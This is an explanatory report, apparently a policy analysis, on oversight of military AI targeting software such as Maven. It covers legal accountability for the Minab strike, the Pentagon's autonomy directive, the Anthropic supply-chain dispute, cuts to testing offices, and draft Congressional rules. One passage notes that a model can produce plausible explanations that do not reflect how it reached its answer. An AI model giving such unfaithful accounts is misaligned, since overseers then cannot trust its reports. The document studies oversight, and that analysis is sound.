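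That conclusion seems too strong for the evidence available in March. Recklessness usually requires awareness of the risk, and an analyst who believes an old label may be careless without being aware of any risk to children. Later reports could change the assessment. If CNN is right that senior commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence, they knew of some risk. It would still matter whether the warnings concerned this building or appeared on hundreds of files at once.

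Neither the United States nor Iran has joined the International Criminal Court, so a trial there is unlikely. According to Just Security, a more realistic route is Article 92 of the US military's criminal code, which covers dereliction of duty. Prosecutors would have to show that a service member had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and negligently failed to perform it. They would not have to prove intent to hit a school, but they would have to identify a particular person who failed in a duty, and the failures at Minab were spread among those who maintained the database, those who built the target and those who approved it. Article 92 also covers only uniformed personnel, so a civilian official or contractor could not be charged under it. A state can be responsible for an unlawful strike even if no court convicts anyone.

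#### What difference the software makes

Bo, relying on early reporting, thought human error was the key factor and AI was unlikely to be the main cause. Bloomberg later reported overreliance on AI, which makes Bo's analysis of what would follow if software had been involved more relevant. Bo argues that planners choose which data such a platform uses, so failing to set it up with current data could breach the duty of precautions. In that case, the breach might have happened months before the strike, when someone connected the old database without adding a check on its age.

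Just Security adds that software may have given an old error a false appearance of analytical confidence. The legal test is still the same. If staff expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence, an investigator should ask why. Relying on that warning function might be reasonable if the unit had tested it, but would be hard to defend if nobody had seen it work.

States must also investigate credible allegations of serious violations. Until the Pentagon releases its review, outsiders cannot tell whether staff made an unreasonable decision about this building or never made one.

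### Directive 3000.09 and software that only recommends

The law of war governs attacks, while the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy, Directive 3000.09, governs weapons. The directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service (2026) describes "appropriate" as a flexible term. The phrase does not require a person to control the weapon by hand, and one decision to send a weapon into an area may be enough.

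The directive divides weapons by who selects the target.

| Class | Who selects the target | Example | Special senior review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | The weapon, after a person activates it | A drone that searches a valley and attacks any launcher it finds | Before development and again before fielding |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon, while a person can stop it | A Patriot battery in automatic mode | The same, with exceptions for defending crewed bases and vehicles against incoming attacks |
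| Semi-autonomous | A person | A missile that homes in on a ship chosen by its operator | None |

Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that software which analyses intelligence, proposes targets or ranks courses of action falls outside all three classes. The directive covers only weapon systems, and a program on a headquarters server carries no weapon. They think policymakers neglected such software on the assumption that it preserves human judgement.

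They are mostly right, although the boundary is less clear than their argument suggests. A semi-autonomous weapon may find possible targets, point them out to its operator and rank them. The directive therefore covers a detection algorithm that runs inside an armed drone, but probably not the same algorithm when it runs in a headquarters and sends its results to a pilot by radio. The arrangement that Palantir described to Janes, in which an approved target goes straight to an aircraft's fire control computer, lies somewhere between the two.

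US targeting doctrine requires staff to validate a target and estimate civilian harm even when they use software that the directive does not cover. But doctrine mainly regulates what people do at each step, while the directive also requires realistic testing of a weapon before it enters service. A target-ranking program outside the directive can therefore reach a headquarters without passing those tests.

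CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole AI-enabled chain as a weapon system, including the software that combines sensor data and selects targets. This would close the gap in testing, but it might do less for human review than its supporters hope. An officer who approves a target would still count as the person who selected it, even if they clicked "accept" without looking. As long as an officer approves each target, the Pentagon could therefore classify the chain as semi-autonomous, which would exempt it from the special senior review.

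Rosen and Anderson-Samways suggest adding more specific requirements: one named person accountable for each engagement, careful review of each target, logs, and readable records of the model's reasoning. The logs would be more reliable than the reasoning records, because a model can produce a plausible explanation that does not reflect how it reached its answer.

#### The 2026 revision

On 5 June 2026, presidential memorandum NSPM-11 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. According to Senator Gallego (2026), the memorandum also aimed to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". In a letter a week later, Gallego asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire by autonomous weapons, semi-autonomous weapons and targeting recommendation systems. By listing recommendation systems separately, he implied that the update should cover them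 too.

Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argued in July for tightening the existing definitions, because people routinely confuse the classes they define. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that some senators would go further and require appropriate human judgement when the military uses AI to plan attacks.

The 90 days ended on 3 September. As of early December, no revised directive appears to be public, and the latest official text is the one that took effect on 25 January 2023. If the Pentagon has changed the rules without publishing them, outsiders can't tell whether the new rules cover Maven.

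### International rules and promises

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. A November 2024 draft, quoted by Dorsey, covers systems that can "identify and/or select, and engage a target" without human intervention in those tasks. Because of the "and" before "engage", the draft excludes software that only recommends. A single click of approval would also seem to count as human intervention, however little the person approving knew, though later drafts may differ.

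Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) urged governments meeting in Geneva in March to strengthen safeguards. The talks work by consensus, so a few objectors can block a treaty.

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, covers decision support. States that endorse it promise measures such as testing, senior oversight of high-consequence uses and training to reduce automation bias. The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands started the same year, also cover military AI in general.

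The UN General Assembly addressed the military use of AI more broadly in a December 2024 resolution. A later resolution, 80/58, led to informal exchanges among states, companies and campaigners in Geneva in June 2026. Human Rights Watch used the exchanges to call for a moratorium on AI-based targeting decisions and to ask states to identify where existing law falls short.

| Process | Covers software that only recommends? | Binding? | Who stands apart |
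|---|---|---|---|
| Talks on autonomous weapons | Not under the 2024 draft | The treaty binds its parties, but the draft does not | Russia, India, Israel and the United States have resisted a new treaty |
| 2023 Political Declaration | Yes | No | China and Russia have not endorsed it |
| REAIM summits | Yes | No | China did not endorse the 2024 or 2026 texts, nor the United States the 2026 one |
| UN exchanges of June 2026 | Yes | No | Russia and North Korea voted against the 2024 resolution |

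The texts that cover decision support are therefore the non-binding ones. Human Rights Watch says their language of "responsibility" could also obscure duties that states already have. For example, a promise to use AI responsibly is weaker than the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target.

The International Committee of the Red Cross bases its position on the existing duties. According to a post on its law and policy blog, cited by Dorsey, software can provide valuable input on whether a person or object is a lawful target but should never replace human judgement. The committee has also warned that algorithms trained on overly permissive targeting rules will spread death and destruction faster and more widely. It cannot bind states, but military lawyers give weight to its reading of the law. Few governments would openly reject the principle that people must decide, but they disagree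 about how much a person has to do for it to count as deciding.

### Four possible lines and one warehouse

Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, compare the two kinds of system by what they do, how they affect the decision to use force and how much of the targeting cycle they cover. Their comparison suggests that a line based only on whether a system fires a weapon will miss a good deal.

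Suppose that on the tenth day of a war, software identifies a warehouse on the edge of a town as an ammunition store, with 87 per cent confidence. It cites lorries that arrive at night and the phone of a known supply officer, detected at the site. No analyst has studied the building before. A targeting officer with four minutes to decide reads the summary and approves the strike, and a pilot bombs the building. The lorries belonged to an aid agency, and the supply officer had gone there to collect food for relatives.

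If the line between advising and selecting targets depends on who fires, the software only advised, because a pilot released the bomb. This test is easy to check from outside, and it separates the case from a drone that selects and attacks targets by itself. But it doesn't cover how anyone chose the warehouse, so the software would still count as advising whether the targeting officer spent four seconds or four days on the decision.

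If the line depends on who nominates the target, this case counts as target selection by software, because the software found the building. But a force could get around this test by having an analyst right-click on each of the software's suggestions and calling the result a human nomination. The test would also treat a warehouse proposed by software as selected by software, even if analysts then studied it for a week. Nomination by software is therefore a poor definition of target selection, though it would be a sensible trigger for extra checks.

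A more revealing test is how much the officer could change. If the officer could only approve or reject a summary, the software had largely selected the target. If the officer could open the images, send a drone for another look or ask the aid agency about its lorries, they had a real chance of changing the result. This test is close to Villar's line, which depends on what the person approving a target can know. The test's weakness is that officers may never use these powers. A headquarters could plant errors to check whether they do, but outsiders would have to trust the results.

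Four minutes was too short for this warehouse, because the building could not move and a drone could have reached it that afternoon. A launcher raising its missile might leave less than four minutes to act. A single legal minimum would therefore be too strict for some targets and too lenient for others. Tying the wait to the target would make more sense, so that a fixed site new to the analysts could not go forward until someone had checked it against fresh evidence from another source.

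The most workable rule would probably combine every test except the one based on who fires. Whenever software nominated a target, the rule would require that the reviewer have independent evidence, the power to act on it and as much time as the target allows. Under this rule, the officer would have had to wait for the drone, which might have shown sacks of flour.

That would slow the force somewhat. If 300 of its 1,000 targets a day were fixed sites that no analyst had studied, and each needed 20 minutes of drone video, the checks would take 100 hours of filming. Five drones could do this in a day if they filmed around the clock and lost no time between sites. Two drones could check only 144 of the sites, leaving the other 156 for later.

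## Who can enforce limits on military use

A rule that an officer must wait for fresh evidence before bombing a warehouse can be enforced only if someone can find out whether the officer waited, and act if not. In the United States, an AI company could write such a rule into its contract, an office inside the Pentagon could enforce it, or Congress could make it law. Events in 2026 put all three under strain.

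### Supplier contracts

Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. CSIS traces this to a partnership with Palantir announced in November 2024. Anthropic signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic loosened its usual terms for national security work but kept two bans, on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Both phrases come from a later court opinion, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

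On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth told the department to require every AI vendor to accept "any lawful use" of its models, as Liang reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). For Anthropic, that meant adding the phrase and deleting the two bans. Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February and gave the company until the 27th to agree. Anthropic refused on the 26th. The bombing of Iran began two days later, with Claude running inside Maven.

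On 3 March, the fourth day of the war, Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems "presents a significant supply chain risk". On 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical, and within 180 days. Under the determination, other Pentagon vendors, including Palantir, also had to remove Claude from anything they used for Pentagon work. President Trump separately ordered all federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months.

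#### Two courts and a replacement

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two laws to designate it a supply chain risk. It argued that the designation was arbitrary, unconstitutional and beyond the department's authority. In August, a federal judge in San Francisco found one of the two designations unlawful. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other, which was made under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. The majority found "ample support" for the department's conclusion that keeping Claude in its systems posed a national security risk covered by that law. Anthropic disagreed and was weighing its options, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*.

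The ruling decided whether the Pentagon could exclude a supplier, and left open whether the supplier's limits were sensible. It may still affect other companies. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), written for the technology trade association CCIA, objects that the decision widens what can count as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors unsure where they stand. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, written by lawyers, suggests that contractors consider dropping Anthropic's products entirely. A company that refuses the Pentagon's terms may therefore lose civilian business as well, which gives the next company a strong reason to accept them.

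By the time the appeals court ruled, the Pentagon had nearly finished replacing Claude. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters on 10 September that about 90 per cent of the work on classified systems had moved to other suppliers and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He said all the Maven work had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The department's own 180-day deadline was 2 September, so it seems to have missed it, unless it granted exemptions.

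Michael called relying on a single model a mistake. That is a fair point about military readiness, but a supplier's power to enforce limits also depends on that reliance. Anthropic was hard to replace in March because connecting each new model to classified systems took a lot of work. Now that several models are connected, the Pentagon can switch to a competitor the next time a supplier refuses. A ban on a particular use will bind the Pentagon only if every supplier insists on it.

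#### What the contract would not have stopped

Anthropic's bans on fully autonomous weapons and surveillance of Americans did not cover decision support for targeting. A weapon is not fully autonomous if a person approves each strike, and ranking Iranian air bases as targets does not involve surveilling Americans. Claude could therefore help rank targets in Iran without breaking either ban, and this would still have been true if Anthropic had won every argument with Hegseth. The software in daily use was recommending targets to people, though the public dispute was about fully autonomous weapons.

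The Pentagon argues that an elected government, rather than a vendor, should set the limits on lawful military action. There are good reasons for this. Voters can remove a president but not a software company's board, and a company may know little about the operation it is restricting. If Maven ran on three models with three sets of vendor rules, an officer might get help with a target from one model and a refusal from another, for reasons no commander had approved.

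The case is weak where it relies on the word "lawful". US policy allows fully autonomous weapons after senior review, and no specific US rule sets how carefully a person must check a target that software recommends. A contract that permits every lawful use therefore leaves the hard questions unresolved. The democratic argument would be much stronger if Congress had legislated on the subject. A company is also free not to sell, and the government could have bought from someone else without declaring the company a security risk.

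OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, whose AI division makes the Grok models, have agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. Hegseth's order made "any lawful use" a condition for vendors, so presumably all three accepted it or something close to it. CSIS, which reports the agreements, does not quote them. Their wording could matter because a company might accept the phrase and still keep safeguards in the model, or the right to have its own engineers watch how customers use it. Michael said in September that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster than either. He was defending his own decision, and speed and popularity do not show which model makes fewer mistakes about targets.

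Even a supplier with strict terms would have trouble enforcing them, because secrecy hides the uses they restrict. Claude reached Maven through Palantir's software on classified networks, so Anthropic's staff probably saw little of what users asked it. A model might receive a request to rank 300 vehicles by importance. The answer might go to an analyst who studies each one for an hour, or to a drone that attacks the top ten without human approval, and the request could look identical in both cases. A supplier can refuse to sign or renew a contract, which may deprive the military of a model for some months, but it has no practical way to stop a particular strike.

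### Oversight inside the Pentagon

Officials inside the department can see much more. With the right clearances, they could open Maven's logs, compare its warnings with the underlying databases and test it on old targets before a war. They could have found out in advance whether it would flag outdated intelligence like that on the Minab school. They can also advise against fielding a system that fails. But the secretary they would be checking controls their posts and budgets.

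In 2022 the Pentagon gave one office the job of overseeing its responsible use of AI. Oliverio reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) that GAO found the office had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, the month the Iran campaign began. Three people could write guidance for the whole department, but they could hardly have tested how each headquarters set up its approvals in Maven, which already had tens of thousands of users.

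The Pentagon's independent weapons testers have also lost staff. In May 2025, according to a memo that GAO reviewed, Hegseth ordered the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation to shrink from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30 and to end its contractor support within seven days. He projected savings of $300 million a year and said the changes would make the forces more lethal and efficient. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reports that staffing partly recovered after a government-wide pause in layoffs. But Liang reports that the department's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. The department therefore reduced several of the groups most likely to notice a problem, including its civilian protection staff, while it expanded Maven.

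Changing the model inside Maven made testing more urgent. Language models differ a good deal in how they respond to the same crisis, and they may differ as much in how they summarise a target file. Headquarters staff who had learned Claude's tendencies would have to learn those of its replacement during a war. Shanahan doubted that anyone had independently evaluated the commercial models before combat, and his doubt applies equally to the new ones.

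#### Who is in charge of Maven

Hegseth's January order pushed the department towards fewer restrictions. It set the new contract term and, in Liang's reading, implied that officials would reassess earlier restraints on AI. The chief AI office, which now oversees Maven, used to report directly to the deputy secretary, but in 2025 the department moved it down to report to the under secretary for research and engineering. Some analysts warned that this could bury AI work in the bureaucracy. Andrew Mapes, the office's acting principal deputy, says in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the opposite has happened and the office can now deliver AI faster. Both sides were mainly discussing how quickly the office could spread AI through the forces, and success at that would not show that it can enforce limits on the same software.

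In September, President Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence, and by late November the office had been renamed the Super Intelligence Office. The new term changes no existing regulation, and Cameron Stanley, who heads the office, said its programmes would continue uninterrupted. The redesigned website matters more for oversight, because it names only Stanley and Mapes, while earlier versions also listed other officials. Vincent reports in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (2026) that Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who directs the Maven programme. An anonymous source said that the Army colonel who had directed the programme no longer held that job and that several other senior posts were empty.

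The explanation may be ordinary, since reorganisations often leave gaps for a few weeks. Savan Kong, a former Pentagon official who now runs an AI start-up, accepts that reorganising is normal but told Vincent that "who runs a program like Maven isn't a minor detail". An investigator looking into Minab would want to question whoever runs it. Secrecy need not stop internal overseers from getting an answer, but it prevents outsiders from learning whether anyone asked, and a warning that a secretary ignores can stay classified for years.

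### Congress

Members of Congress don't owe their jobs to the defence secretary, and they can refuse money, demand classified briefings and change the law, but they use these powers slowly. A hearing on 16 September came more than six months after the strike on Minab. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses there told lawmakers that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. This directly challenged the assurance that Admiral Cooper had given in March. A public hearing can establish that the question is open, but witnesses can't use classified error rates there to settle it.

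Letters from members of Congress have achieved less. Neither Senator Gallego's questions about the weapons directive nor the July demand for the Minab findings had received a public answer by late November. Members may have received answers in private, but the public cannot judge their quality.

#### What the defence bills would require

The defence authorisation act is the most promising place for a binding rule, because Congress passes one every year. The act for fiscal 2026 already calls for a framework for assessing AI models and deals with waivers for autonomous weapons, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. For fiscal 2027, committees in both chambers drafted provisions that go further.

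The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft, finished in June, would require the Pentagon to ensure "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase already in Directive 3000.09. It would also require systems to let commanders and operators "exercise ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes how Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona had pressed for that idea. Most of the text follows a bill by two other Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted the text. The draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, so its supporters evidently saw no conflict between wider use and firmer rules.

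The House text began in a subcommittee in May as section 1513 of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. It is looser, but it directly addresses the gap in the directive. It covers AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions associated with the employment of force", and lists planning, target development, weapon selection and recommendations to engage, so Maven would clearly fall under it. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* also highlighted this wording.

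| | Senate committee draft, June 2026 | House section 1513, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Requirements written into law | An order to the Pentagon to update its own policies within a year |
| Systems covered | Autonomous weapons and military AI | The same weapons, semi-autonomous ones, and software that only supports or recommends |
| Human role | Supervision, with a way to intervene or shut the system down | "Realistic and combat-effective" rules on intervention and override |
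| Records | The data and logic behind target selection | "Appropriate" rules on auditability and traceability |
| Testing | Realistic conditions, against enemies who adapt | In proportion to the risk of the mission |
| Nuclear weapons | No AI in a decision to launch or detonate | Not mentioned |

The Senate's draft rule on records could do the most to settle the disputes over Iran and Somalia. If the military again said that it could not tell whether a particular strike had used AI, it would be admitting that it had broken the law, at least for systems the draft covers. The draft would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If a reviewer removed a clinic from a target list at the last minute, the case could be recorded there, and over time such cases would help show how often reviewers catch errors. The House subcommittee proposed a similar reporting programme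 for AI incidents.

The rule on human judgement would probably change less. A headquarters could satisfy it with a supervisor, a stop button and a trained officer who approves each target after 20 seconds, because the draft, as Liang describes it, sets no standard for how well people must review what they approve. The draft would also give much of the testing to the office that Hegseth cut, so the requirement could fail for lack of staff. The nuclear ban makes the same distinction between recommending and deciding, since it applies to the decision to launch but would still allow AI to propose targets for nuclear weapons. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had introduced a separate bill to ban that too.

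The House text gives the Pentagon more discretion. The department would write the categories, decide what counts as appropriate, and set procedures for quickly fielding a system again after a change to its model or data. Those procedures could have applied when the Pentagon replaced Claude. The section also states that it does not require the department to suspend current operations while it works on the policy. But the department would report to the armed services committees twice a year until the end of 2032 on which systems it had reviewed and whether it had approved, restricted or suspended them.

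Some outside groups wanted Congress to do more. In July, Wilbanks and Chappell argued in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) that the proposals in Congress left important gaps in protecting civilians. In October, the Center for American Progress urged lawmakers in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) to include robust limits in the final act.

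#### Where the bill stands

The House passed its bill on 22 July. On 8 December, the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released text that negotiators had drawn from that bill and the committee's own. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reports that the two chambers' versions still differed that day. The negotiators may have changed or dropped either AI provision, so the wording quoted above shows what the two committees wanted in May and June but may not become law.

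The compromise bill sets no limits on the Iran war, according to The Defense Post's *Final $1.14 Trillion US Defense Bill Leaves Out Iran War Limits* (2026), but it adds oversight of the war and of Hegseth, according to Myers's *Congress is putting Iran war and counter-cartel oversight, and more, into law* (2026). Congress typically finds oversight easier to agree on than limits, since having to report to a committee restricts a president much less than a ban. The bill also includes legislation on the State Department, intelligence, water projects and forests, according to the table of contents of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Few members would vote against all of that over a paragraph on targeting software, so a provision on such software is more likely to become law if it gets into the final text and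 has little chance if it does not.

Congress can see classified records if it insists, but it depends on the Pentagon to keep them and describe them honestly. It can also cut off a system's funding, though it would be very unlikely to do so during a war. If the House provision survived unchanged and the president signed the bill before the end of December, the first progress report would be due in about June 2027 and the new policy by December 2027. Until then, the Pentagon could keep using Maven under its existing rules.
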